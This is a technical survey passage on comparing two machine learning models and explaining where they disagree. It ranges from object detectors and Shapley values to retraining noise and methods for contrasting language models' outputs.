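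### Outputs that need matching first

An object detector returns a list of boxes for each photograph, each with a class and a confidence. Two lists are rarely identical, so d needs a rule for when two boxes count as the same. The usual rule uses intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

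*Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) compares two detectors on the objects that human annotators marked. It matches each detector's boxes to these objects with the same algorithm that the standard accuracy score for detectors uses, typically requiring the right class and an overlap of more than 0.5. Each marked object then belongs to one of four sets: found by both detectors, only by the first, only by the second, or by neither. The merged output describes an object rather than a photograph, and it records which detector found the object when only one did.

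The alternative would be to match the two detectors' boxes directly to each other. Theodoridis and colleagues decided against it because the resulting pairs might have no bearing on the accuracy score, and they call direct matching "not well-defined". A small calculation shows how far the two rules can diverge. Take a marked object 100 pixels wide and boxes of the same size that are shifted sideways:

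| First detector's box | Second detector's box | Overlap with the object | Overlap between the boxes | Matched through the object | Matched directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels right | 35 pixels right | 0.54 and 0.48 | 0.90 | differ | same |
| 30 pixels left | 30 pixels right | 0.54 and 0.54 | 0.25 | same | differ |

In the first row, two nearly identical boxes count as a difference because only one of them meets the 0.5 threshold for matching the object. In the second, two boxes that barely overlap count as agreement. The first row would also count as "same" at a threshold of 0.4, where both boxes would match the object, or 0.6, where neither would.

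Theodoridis and colleagues tried the method on the validation images of MS-COCO, 5,000 photographs with about 37,000 marked objects. They compared two versions of the detector Mask R-CNN, one using ConvNeXt-v2 to process the image and the other using ViTDet. The ConvNeXt version had a slightly higher overall score and found clearly more of the objects. The sets showed that ViTDet also found some objects that ConvNeXt missed, though far fewer than the reverse.

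In a second test, Theodoridis and colleagues ran a single detector on the original photographs and on copies with added noise. With the noise, the detector missed many objects, as expected, but it also found some that it had missed in the clean photographs, which they call unexpected. Some of these new detections could come from boxes close to the threshold, where a small shift can turn a miss into a match. The sets alone are not enough to distinguish such shifts from a real change in what the detector recognises.

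When a detector misses an object, the method records the type of error, such as the right place with the wrong class or the right class with a badly placed box. A table of these types for the two detectors shows whether they fail on the same object in the same way. An analyst can also draw heatmaps from both detectors for the objects that only one of them found, which narrows down where to look when a detector produces over 100,000 boxes.

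Unlike most merged outputs, this one needs true labels, so any objects missing from the labels are also missing from its results. Two later re-annotations of the same photographs contain about 41,000 and 47,000 objects instead of the original 37,000. The method also ignores false alarms, so the four sets can be the same as for two identical detectors even if one detector reports a hundred objects that don't exist and the other reports none. Including false alarms would require matching the two detectors' boxes to each other, which Theodoridis and colleagues leave for later work.

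### Smooth stand-ins when training maximises disagreement

One can compute the 0-1 indicator directly for two fixed models, but it is a poor objective for training one model to disagree with the other. Gradient descent adjusts a model's scores in small steps that improve the objective. A small change in scores usually leaves the label unchanged, so the indicator stays the same and provides no direction for the next step. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute. The literature also calls these substitutes surrogates, but they are loss functions, not readable models.

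In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues examine stand-ins for one such objective, the disagreement discrepancy. A second model, the critic, should agree with a fixed model on familiar "source" data and disagree with it on new "target" data. The discrepancy is their disagreement rate on the target data minus their disagreement rate on the source data. If training finds a critic with a high discrepancy, we can infer little about the right answers on the target data from the fixed model's behaviour on the source data.

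Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) turned this into an upper bound on the model's error on unlabeled target data. The bound is the sum of the source error, the largest discrepancy a critic achieves, and a correction for sample size. It holds with a chosen probability if the model's discrepancy with the true labels is no larger than its discrepancy with the critic. A stand-in that leads to a poor critic therefore makes the bound too low.

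Let y be the fixed model's label for an input, K the number of classes, s_c the critic's raw score for class c and q_c its probability for that class. All the approaches reward agreement on source data with the usual loss, −ln q_y. They differ in how they reward disagreement on target data:

- Rosenfeld and Garg minimise ln(1 + exp(s_y − the average of the other raw scores)).
- Ginsberg and colleagues (2023), who use disagreement to detect harmful changes in data, minimise the average of −ln q_c over all classes other than y.
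- Marchant and colleagues propose −ln(1 − q_y).

The three are identical when there are two classes. Marchant and colleagues prove that with more than two classes, the first two are inconsistent, meaning that a critic may fail to maximise the true discrepancy even if it minimises the stand-in perfectly, with unlimited data and no limit on its complexity.

To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with the model wherever an input is more common in the target data than in the source data. Suppose there are ten classes and an input is three times as common in the target data. Ginsberg and colleagues' loss rewards raising the probability of every class except y, the model's predicted label. The best critic therefore gives y a probability of 1/4 and spreads the other 3/4 evenly over the remaining nine classes, or about 0.08 each. The label y still has the highest probability, so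 the critic agrees with the model when it should disagree.

With K classes, this critic disagrees only on inputs that are more than K − 1 times as common in the target data, which is nine times for ten classes. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares y with the average of the other classes rather than the strongest, so its factor is (2K − 2)/K. That is 1.8 for ten classes and never more than 2, so the flaw is much milder.

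Marchant and colleagues' loss puts no condition on how the critic divides the remaining probability, so the critic can give 3/4 to a single class, which then becomes its label. They present the loss as the first with a proof of consistency, but the proof appears to have a gap. It assumes that the most probable class must have a probability above one half, which is true only with two classes. In the ten-class example, the critic that spreads 3/4 evenly over nine classes also minimises the new loss but still agrees with the model, so minimising the loss does not guarantee the right solution. Training probably favours the right solution, though. When the critic starts out in agreement with the model, each step raises the other classes in proportion to their current probability, so the most probable of them tends to increase its lead.

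The choice of stand-in has a large effect on the results. One test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as source data, with a frosted version as the target:

| Stand-in | Largest discrepancy found | Resulting bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginsberg and colleagues | 0.059 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | about 0.155 | 0.265 | 0.169 |
| Marchant and colleagues | 0.457 | 0.567 | 0.169 |

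These are estimates of the same maximum, and the researchers measured each one with the true 0-1 indicator after training, so the largest is closest to that maximum. The other two searches missed a critic with a discrepancy of 0.457. Marchant and colleagues caution against reading much into any single pair of datasets, since they ran each only once and several steps involve randomness. But across 130 combinations of models and data shifts, the new loss found a larger value than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of cases. It also helped to detect harmful shifts in heart-disease records with five classes. With ten target records, the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.82 to 0.91.

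A better search does not always give a more useful bound. On the 17 pairs of datasets without deliberate tampering for which Marchant and colleagues list all three results, the bound failed (fell below the actual error) five times with Ginsberg and colleagues' loss, once with the new loss and never with Rosenfeld and Garg's. The bound was also 1.000, which rules out nothing, for seven pairs with the new loss and three with Rosenfeld and Garg's. The new loss has a clearer advantage for models trained to make source and target data hard to tell apart. For these, the bound failed six times with the new loss and 13 times with Rosenfeld and Garg's.

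## When explaining the difference directly gives a different answer

The main argument for merging two models' outputs before explaining them is that doing so can reveal what separate explanations miss. Whether it does depends on the difference function, the explanation method and the models. With Shapley values and the signed difference, merging first reveals nothing new, because subtracting one model's explanation from the other's gives exactly the same numbers.

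### Subtracting before or after explaining

To compute Shapley values, an analyst needs a model's average prediction for an input x when only some features are known. Call the set of known features S. The usual method fills in the other features from m background records, b₁ to b_m, and averages the predictions of the model f:

v_f(S) = (1/m) Σᵢ f(x on the features in S, bᵢ on the rest).

With n features, the Shapley value of feature j is

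φⱼ(f) = Σ w(S) · [v_f(S with j added) − v_f(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!.

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight w(S) is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Now let f be A − B. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so v_{A−B}(S) = v_A(S) − v_B(S) for every S. Each square bracket therefore splits into A's bracket minus B's. The weights depend only on the number of features, so they are the same for both models, and

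φⱼ(A − B) = φⱼ(A) − φⱼ(B).

The proof requires the same background records for both models. Suppose a bank explains its old model against last year's applicants, whose average income was 40,000, and its new model against this year's, whose average is 50,000. Both models are the same linear score, which adds 0.01 for every 1,000 of income. For an applicant who earns 60,000, income gets a value of 0.20 under the old model and 0.10 under the new one. Subtracting these values attributes a difference of 0.10 to income, even though the models are identical. The values must also be on the same scale as the difference being explained, since subtracting log-odds values explains the difference in log-odds, not in probability.

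Some other methods are linear in the same way. A partial-dependence curve is an average of predictions, so subtracting one model's curve from another's gives the curve for the models' signed difference. If an analyst fits a linear surrogate to each model's scores by least squares on the same inputs, subtracting the coefficients gives the surrogate for the signed difference.

Ranking features by average importance is not linear, because it drops the sign of each value before averaging. If age adds 0.2 for the young and subtracts 0.2 for the old in model A, and does the reverse in model B, its average importance is 0.2 in both models, but its values in the two models differ by 0.4 for everyone. Maier found a case like this in the Boston house-price data, where classifier B was trained on records with the building-age variable reversed. Age had only medium importance in each classifier. When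 Maier subtracted the SHAP values input by input and then ranked the features, age came first with 0.13, while the feature that dominated both classifiers had 0.09. Two separate rankings would have hidden the planted change, but subtracting the separate SHAP values revealed it without a difference model.

### A disagreement that takes two features

The 0-1 indicator is not linear in the models' outputs, and a small example shows the effect. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Model A outputs x₁ and model B outputs x₂, so the signed difference is x₁ − x₂, and the indicator is 1 when exactly one feature is 1. The table gives the average value of each function when the analyst knows neither feature, one of them or both.

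| Known features | Signed difference at (1, 0) | Indicator at (1, 0) | Signed difference at (1, 1) | Indicator at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With two features, the Shapley value is half the change when the feature comes first plus half the change when it comes second.

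- At (1, 0), the signed difference gives x₁ a value of ½(½ − 0) + ½(1 − ½) = ½. The sum for x₂ is the same, so it also gets ½.
- At (1, 0), the indicator gives each feature ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ¼.
- At (1, 1), the signed difference gives x₁ a value of ½(½ − 0) + ½(0 + ½) = ½ and x₂ a value of ½(−½ − 0) + ½(0 − ½) = −½.
- At (1, 1), the indicator gives each feature ½(½ − ½) + ½(0 − ½) = −¼.

For the indicator, the first half of every sum is zero because knowing one feature does not help the analyst predict whether the models disagree. All the credit therefore comes from the interaction, and the Shapley formula splits it equally among the features.

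At (1, 1), the signed values show that A's output is high because of x₁ and B's because of x₂, and that the two contributions cancel. The indicator's values show that the two features together rule out a disagreement. Someone who wants to know why the models agree on this input needs the indicator's values, and subtracting separate SHAP values does not give them.

It is possible to say exactly what the separate values lack. When both models output 0 or 1, the indicator equals A + B − 2AB, so by linearity

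φⱼ(indicator) = φⱼ(A) + φⱼ(B) − 2φⱼ(AB).

The product AB is 1 when both models output 1, and neither model's own explanation covers it. At (1, 0), the values of AB are 1/8 for x₁ and −3/8 for x₂. The formula gives ½ + 0 − 2/8 = ¼ for x₁ and 0 − ½ + 6/8 = ¼ for x₂, as before.

For the absolute difference between two scores, merging the outputs before explaining them matters only in some cases. If A's score is at least as high as B's on every combination of features that SHAP evaluates, the absolute and signed differences are the same function, and merging first adds nothing. Merging first starts to matter when the sign of the difference changes between combinations.

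### Whether the models or their difference is simpler

This example is also a bad case for a direct difference tree. The models disagree on half of all inputs, and after a test on either x₁ or x₂ alone, they still disagree on half of the inputs on each side. An ordinary tree algorithm chooses each test by its immediate gain, so x₁ and x₂ look no better than irrelevant features. With eight irrelevant yes-or-no features also in the table, sampling noise determines the first test, which is on x₁ or x₂ only about one time in five. Yet each model on its own needs only one test, and a reader who sees "A is x₁" and "B is x₂" can work out where they disagree.

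This failure comes from using greedy search on the indicator, and merging can still work with a more informative label. If the merged label records both models' outputs, it has four equally common values, and a test on x₁ leaves only two on each side. Greedy search can also find this test when a regression tree is trained on the signed difference, because the test reduces the variance from ½ to ¼. The Joint Surrogate Tree would diverge at the root, because one test separates A's labels perfectly, and would return the two correct rules.

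In the reverse case, two complicated models are identical except where a feature x₃, spread evenly between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.8. There they always give opposite labels. One test now describes the difference perfectly, however complicated the models are. Separate surrogates do much worse if they are too shallow to imitate the models well. Suppose each surrogate matches its model on 90% of inputs and their errors are independent:

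- Where the models agree, the surrogates differ whenever exactly one of them errs, which happens on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of these inputs. That is 14.4% of all inputs.
- Where the models differ, the surrogates also differ unless exactly one of them errs. They catch 82% of the disagreements, or 16.4% of all inputs.

Precision is then 16.4/(16.4 + 14.4), or 0.53. If the models differ only where x₃ exceeds 0.98, precision falls to 0.09, because the real differences become a tenth as common while the false ones hardly change. Precision would be higher if the surrogates made the same mistakes, since shared errors cancel. But decision trees are unstable: a small change in the labels can alter the first test and everything below it.

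So the analyst should explain the difference directly when it is simpler than the models, and explain the models separately when each is simple and the disagreement comes from their combination. The analyst often can't tell in advance which case applies. The difference is probably simple if one model is an update of the other that adds data about one group of customers, but it may not be if different teams built the two models.

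Experiments by Haldar and colleagues, which varied the maximum tree depth from 3 to 10, fit this rule only loosely. In 19 of 26 pairs of models, separate surrogates tended to have the highest F1 scores and direct trees the lowest. But separate surrogates offered a worse trade-off between F1 score and number of rules than direct or joint trees on 20 of the 26 pairs, which gives someone who can read only twenty rules a reason to avoid them.

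Direct trees mostly did best on the pairs that disagreed on more than half of the inputs. On several pairs with rarer disagreements, shallow direct trees had precision and recall close to zero, while the other methods found some of the regions of disagreement. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, where one label is much rarer than the other. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because on census data a direct tree scored 0.92 for two models that disagreed on only 20% of inputs.

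A direct tree labels a region "differ" only when the models disagree on more than half of its inputs, which probably explains part of the gap. Separate surrogates label a region "differ" whenever their own labels differ, even if the real models disagree on only a third of its inputs. On two pairs of credit models, 40% and 30% of the inputs that the separate surrogates flagged were real disagreements, so a direct tree that isolated the same regions would have labelled them "agree". Lowering the direct tree's threshold might recover many of the disagreements it seems to miss, while causing more false alarms.

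### The same choice in treatment-effect estimation

Statisticians face a similar choice when they estimate how the effect of a treatment varies between people. The effect is the difference between the expected outcome with the treatment and the expected outcome without it. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) compares several ways to estimate it. The T-learner fits a separate model to each group and subtracts their predictions, which is like fitting a separate surrogate to each classifier. The S-learner fits a single model with the treatment as an extra input, which is like fitting one model to both classifiers with the classifier's identity as an input.

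Their worked example shows how subtraction can create a difference. The true effect is 1 for everyone, but only ten people are treated and many are untreated. A straight line is a sensible fit for ten points, while the larger group supports a more detailed curve with jumps at 0 and 0.5. Subtracting one from the other gives an estimated effect that jumps in both places. Each fit is reasonable on its own, but neither was chosen to estimate the difference.

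Künzel and colleagues propose the X-learner as a remedy. For each treated person, it uses the model of the untreated group to estimate the missing outcome, and it does the reverse for each untreated person. This gives an estimated effect for every individual. The X-learner then fits models to these effects and averages their predictions. It has to estimate the missing outcomes because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Künzel and colleagues write that if individual effects were observable, one could simply fit a regression to them and choose its form to suit the effect.

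Someone comparing two machine learning models is in that position, because both models can process the same input. The merged outputs are the individual effects, without noise if the models are deterministic, so there is no need for an X-learner. The unequal group sizes that caused the trouble in the worked example also disappear. With least-squares surrogates fitted to the same inputs, the problem cannot arise, because subtracting before or after fitting gives the same result. The problem remains for trees and other methods that choose their structure separately for each model.

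The part of the argument about simplification carries over to surrogate trees. *On Inductive Biases for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2021) points out that penalising each outcome model's complexity separately makes each function simple but leaves their difference unstable, which favours finding variation in the effect. *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) adds that this variation can be spurious, particularly when the effect is simpler than the outcomes. Similarly, depth limits on surrogate trees keep each tree readable but don't keep the difference between the trees simple.

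Using a single model does not always prevent this. When Künzel and colleagues used random forests as the S-learner in their example, 97.5% of the trees split on the treatment first. After that split, the method was the same as fitting two separate models and performed similarly badly. A fusion model of two classifiers could do the same if the classifier's identity is the strongest predictor of the output.

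The closest parallel to model comparison is *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), where the outcome of every treatment is known for every case. In a synthetic test, the outcomes were nonlinear functions of the features, but the best choice of treatment followed a linear rule. Learning the rule directly performed close to the best possible and clearly beat fitting a logistic regression to each outcome. But on real data about antibiotics, the two approaches did about equally well. The synthetic test shows that the advantage can be large, but that test was designed to favour the direct approach.

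The review *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (2020) therefore advises researchers to use what they know about the effect's complexity to choose a method. Künzel and colleagues found that no method was best in all their simulations, which ranged from no effect for anyone to completely unrelated outcomes in the two groups.

### Disagreement that comes from retraining

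All these methods rely on the disagreement having a pattern. But some of it may come from randomness in training, as it did among the image classifiers that Bhojanapalli and colleagues retrained. Watson-Daniels and colleagues study the same kind of instability as "predictive churn", meaning changes in predictions when a model is updated.

Suppose someone retrains a two-class model many times on the same data, and let p be the share of copies that give a particular input the positive label. Two independently trained copies disagree on that input with probability

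2p(1 − p),

which is zero when all copies agree and never exceeds ½. A random forest of 100 trees makes this concrete. If each tree votes for a label, and every retraining draws a new set of trees at random from the same data, the results are roughly:

| Average share of trees voting for the positive label | Copies that predict the positive label | Chance that two copies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
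| 0.55 | 84% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 98% | 4% |
| 0.70 | nearly 100% | close to 0% |

These disagreements occur mostly where the forest's vote is nearly tied. A difference model could easily find this pattern if one of its features were the forest's vote share. If its features are age and income instead, the near-ties may form a thin, winding strip that no small tree can describe. Even from a good description, the reader would learn only that the copies disagree where both are unsure.

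The direction of such a disagreement has no pattern, because the chance that the first copy predicts yes and the second no is p(1 − p), the same as the chance of the reverse. An analyst can therefore test for a real update by taking only the inputs on which the models disagree and training a tree to predict which model gave the positive label. If the tree does better than guessing on new inputs, the two models differ systematically. The difference may still be specific to these two copies, because a random start can change how a model treats a whole group of inputs.

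### Checking a difference rule

The first safeguard is to measure fidelity on held-out inputs, where a rule is useful only if its precision is clearly above the disagreement rate. A low score could mean that the disagreement has no pattern or that the tree failed to find one, as with x₁ and x₂.

A more flexible model can help to tell whether a small tree missed a pattern or the disagreement was random. For two census models that disagreed on 8% of inputs, Haldar and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.17 for a direct tree and 0.61 for boosted trees, so there was a pattern to find. On one pair of credit models, the scores were 0.02 and 0.05. These low scores don't prove that the disagreement was random, because both methods flag an input only when disagreement seems more likely than not, and retraining alone never raises the expected disagreement rate above one half. It is therefore better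 to check whether the difference model ranks disagreements above agreements, for example with the area under the ROC curve.

Shuffling the merged labels shows what the same procedure would find in noise. The analyst randomly shuffles the labels among the training inputs, retrains the tree with the same settings, scores it on the untouched held-out inputs, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the real score is no better than most of the shuffled ones, the rules may be due to chance. This check matters most for trees without a minimum leaf size, which can produce a long list of rules from any labels.

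This check is also necessary when the models disagree very rarely. Haldar and colleagues trained two decision trees to recognise poisonous mushrooms, one with at most five levels and the other with at most ten. Their accuracies were 99.88% and 100%, so they disagreed on about three of the roughly 2,400 test mushrooms. The direct difference tree relied on the stalk root, the population type and the cap surface, while the most important feature in both classifiers was the absence of odour. The direct tree could be right, because the classifiers may well differ only in their lower levels, but with so few disagreements it could also be fitting chance patterns.

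A rule that beats the shuffled labels can still be wrong about most of the inputs it flags, and neither check can show that an update caused the difference. To show that, the analyst needs a second pair of models, trained in the same way with new random seeds. XGBoost returns the same model for every seed by default, so for models like it, the analyst can resample the training records instead. The rules from the first pair should also hold for the second. Retesting them on the first pair is not enough, because the tree selected those regions for their high disagreement.

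With two copies of the old model and two of the new, the analyst can also separate the update's effect from the noise. Let p and q be the shares of old and new copies that give an input the positive label. An old and a new copy disagree with probability p + q − 2pq. Two old copies disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two new ones with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

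(p − q)².

The excess is therefore zero if the update did not change how likely the model is to give that input a positive label, and greater than zero otherwise. If p = q = 0.5, an old and a new copy disagree half the time, as do two old copies. If p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, an old and a new copy disagree 82% of the time, compared with 18% for two copies of the same version. The analyst would average over all the inputs in a difference region, since two copies of each version give little information about any single input.

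The same comparison would help interpret the weak rules that Rida and colleagues obtained under slight noise. Their forests involve random sampling, so some of the disagreement was probably unrelated to the drift. Measuring the disagreement between two forests trained on the unaltered data would show how much.

Retraining can be too expensive for a large model, and it is impossible for an outsider who has access only to a web interface. A rule that fails on the second pair may also still be true of the first. If a bank has replaced one model with another, and tests on held-out applicants confirm that the two disagree on people with short credit histories, those people do get different decisions, but the bank can't tell them that the new data are the reason.

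## Comparing language models, whose answers have no simple test of equality

An analyst can check whether two labels match or subtract one score from another, but a language model that writes free text returns neither labels nor scores. One model may give the capital of France as "Paris" and another as "It's Paris." If d recorded only exact matches, it would return "different" for nearly every prompt (the text a user gives the model), and the merged output would have almost no variation to explain.

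A single language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemma model with extra training to assume that its user is a woman. Asked for safety tips for a Morocco travel guide, the model addressed the reader as a woman in 30% of its answers. Two independent answers from this model therefore differ in that respect with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

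A comparison of two models needs this self-difference as its baseline. As with retrained copies of a model, the analyst takes the average difference between A's and B's answers to the same prompt and subtracts the average difference between two answers from the same model, averaged over A and B.

Switching off random sampling removes most of the difference between repeated runs of the same model, but it also hides how likely each model was to give its answer. A model that would say yes to a yes-or-no question 51% of the time then looks like the opposite of one that would say yes 49% of the time, and identical to one that would say yes 99% of the time.

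### One question and three answers

In an invented example, someone asks whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat. Model A answers, "No, you shouldn't eat it," and model B answers, "Yes, you can eat it." On a second try, A answers, "Throw it away, because bacteria multiply in cooked rice at room temperature." There are three common substitutes for exact match:

- **Likelihood.** The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model would write exactly that text. A low value means that the model makes the text likely.
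- **Embedding distance.** An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The distance between two lists measures how far apart the answers are.
- **A judge.** Another language model reads both answers and decides which one shows more of some property.

The numbers below are made up but plausible.

| Measure | A's first answer and B's answer | A's two answers |
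|---|---|---|
| Exact match | different | different |
| Embedding distance | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Judge: which is more cautious? | A's | neither |
| Judge: which explains more? | neither | the second |

| Text | NLL under A | NLL under B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first answer | 2.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| A's second answer | 8.0 | 10.0 | −2.0 |
| B's answer | 9.0 | 1.5 | +7.5 |

A's first answer is closer in embedding distance to B's answer than to A's second answer. A's first answer and B's answer give opposite advice, but both are short and they share most of their words. The judge detects the difference in advice only if the analyst asks about caution. If the analyst asks about explanation, the judge finds a difference between A's two answers and none between the models.

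Likelihood is computed for one text at a time. Under A alone, B's answer scores 9.0 and A's own second answer scores nearly as high, at 8.0, because longer texts are less probable. Telling these answers apart requires comparing their likelihoods under both models. B's answer is about 1,800 times as probable under B as under A (e^7.5), while A's second answer is about seven times as probable under A as under B. But these likelihoods don't measure whether two answers give opposite advice, as A's and B's do here.

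### The probability of a given text

Methods that use likelihood avoid the self-difference problem. A model assigns the same probability to a fixed text each time, so comparing the model with itself gives a difference of zero.

*Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the difference in negative log-likelihood, D = NLL_A − NLL_B. It considers all texts of a given length to which at least one of the models gives a fairly high probability, rather than a benchmark. In a hypothetical example, A specialises in code and B in mathematics. The text "i=i+1" has a low NLL under A, because it is an ordinary instruction in a program, and a high NLL under B, because it is false as an equation, so D is strongly negative.

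The method collects the texts whose NLL under A falls within a chosen range, and separately does the same for B. The range excludes the lowest values, which mostly belong to meaningless repetition. It then scores each text with both models and counts how many texts have each value of D. There are too many texts to list, so Liu and colleagues sample them, starting from random tokens and making random changes that tend to lower the NLL. This favours the most probable texts, so they reweight the sample to make every text in the range count equally.

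Liu and colleagues' toy example has five texts in A's range and six in B's. B gives a higher NLL than A to three of A's five, and A gives a higher NLL than B to three of B's six. Liu and colleagues count these six texts as disagreements. But two of the three from A's range are also in B's, so both models give them high probability, and A's is just higher. A stricter cut-off for D would leave only the larger differences.

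There are usually far more improbable texts than probable ones, so most of the texts probably lie near the top of the chosen range. Because every text counts equally, the result depends on where the analyst sets that limit. Users may also never type most of these texts. The approach makes more sense for detecting copies, one of the uses that Liu and colleagues tested. When they added small random noise to a model's weights, as someone might do to disguise a stolen model, the comparison showed a distinctive pattern.

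In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for groups of words, in context, that one model predicts better than another, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements. They took about 80 million words from web pages, code, books, academic papers and Wikipedia. For each word, they joined a 768-number embedding of the word in its context to the probabilities that the two models gave it. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting lists of numbers. This small network learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 3,000, many of them with a meaning that people can name.

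For each feature, Tjuatja and Neubig grouped up to 50 of the words that activated it most strongly. They kept the group if the median gap between the models' probabilities was more than 0.1, or if the median gap in log-probability was more than 1 (a ratio above e). A language model then named each group, and the researchers corrected or discarded poor names.

The results include differences that an average over all the text does not show. Perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per word, is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 9.9, and the version trained for chat had 13.9. Yet the chat version did better in 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished the two, including groups of conversational phrases. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, but their comparison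 produced more groups than any other. The Llama models were better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and the OLMo models were better at predicting semicolons and some HTML.

This evidence is somewhat circular. To make performance count for more in the autoencoder's training, Tjuatja and Neubig scaled up the two probabilities until they made up 70% of the input's magnitude. The groups therefore form partly around the performance gap, which the researchers then measured on the same words they had used for training. Their check on new text is better evidence. They had the 13-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models generate text freely and counted how often each used eight strings chosen based on the groups. Although a model that predicts a string well need not write it often, six of the eight were significantly more frequent in the expected model's text.

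Kempf and colleagues tried a related approach on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each position in an answer, they divided the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models' next-token probabilities by the sum of the two distributions' entropies. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, so dividing by it gives the score a kind of built-in self-difference baseline. The score tends to be high where the two models concentrate their probability on different tokens. At one such position, all 20 continuations from one version opened a formula with two dollar signs, while all 20 from the other used one. The differences were real, but most concerned formatting or minor wording.

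### Learning inputs on which two classifiers diverge

Likelihood methods search existing or sampled text. Malladi, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning*, instead construct inputs on which two classifiers disagree and have a language model describe them. Their method, SLED, compares classifiers rather than models that write free text, but the resulting explanation is in ordinary language. It has four steps:

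1. Start from random inputs.
2. Adjust some of them in small gradient steps until the classifiers give different labels.
3. Adjust the others until the classifiers give the same label.
4. Show both sets to a language model and ask it when the classifiers diverge and when they converge.

For an input s and classifiers f₁ and f₂, each gradient step lowers

α · CE(f₁(s), f₂(s)) + β · dist(s).

CE is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, which is low when f₂ gives a high probability to the classes that f₁ favours. Setting α to 1 brings the outputs together, and setting it to −1 drives them apart. The second term measures the input's distance from ten real examples, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the features. Its weight β is 10 while the input is unusually far from these examples and drops to 0.05 once the input is close enough. DiRo2C, Staufer's method for tabular data, also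 rewards disagreement and closeness, but searches by random mutation and does not need gradients.

Gradient steps can't change one word into another, so for text SLED adjusts an embedding of a whole sentence. A fitted linear map translates this embedding from one classifier's embedding space to the other's. Finally, SLED replaces each adjusted embedding with the nearest sentence from a collection that a language model wrote for the task. The published algorithm does not check whether the classifiers still disagree on that sentence.

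Malladi and colleagues scored each explanation by giving it to another language model, which used it to predict whether the classifiers would agree on an input. "Faithfulness" is the share of correct predictions on the constructed inputs that the explanation was based on. "Simulatability" is the share of correct predictions on new, real inputs. The classifiers agreed on half of these, so guessing scores 0.50.

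| Tasks | Method | Faithfulness | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on tables | SLED | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Ten on tables | Best alternative | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Three on text | SLED | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Three on text | Language model with the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Simulatability matters more than faithfulness, because a language model can score well on faithfulness by listing the examples it saw. Malladi and colleagues suspect that this happened when five examples were enough for very high faithfulness. On the wine quality data, faithfulness was 0.97 but simulatability was only 0.61. According to one explanation for those data, the classifiers diverge when volatile acidity is between 0.08 and 0.554, among other conditions, and converge when it is between 0.0845 and 0.5809. These ranges are almost the same, so volatile acidity hardly helps a reader tell the two cases apart.

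On tables, the alternatives that SLED outperformed did no better than guessing. Without the distance term, SLED's simulatability also fell to about 0.50 on most of these tasks, so it needs to stay close to real data. In a study, ten people with a background in computer science used the explanations to predict whether the models would agree, and were right 63.5% of the time. They rated the explanations 4.61 out of 5 for informativeness, which is high given their accuracy.

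### Descriptions that a judge can test

For free-text answers, analysts more often ask a language model to describe how two sets of answers differ and then test the description on other answers. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of this approach. A "vibe" is a scale on which answers can differ, such as from formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes these scales. Two judge models then score each pair of answers in a validation set as 1 if model A's answer is higher on the scale than model B's, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they are about the same.

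The average of these scores over all pairs measures how consistently the vibe separates the models. VibeCheck drops a vibe if this average is below 0.05 or if Cohen's kappa between the judges is below 0.2. It then looks for new vibes in the pairs where the existing ones fail to identify the model. In a comparison of Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the vibes predicted which model wrote an answer with 80% accuracy, but which answer people preferred with only 61% accuracy. Llama's answers were funnier and used more examples, while the other two models commented more on ethics and limitations.

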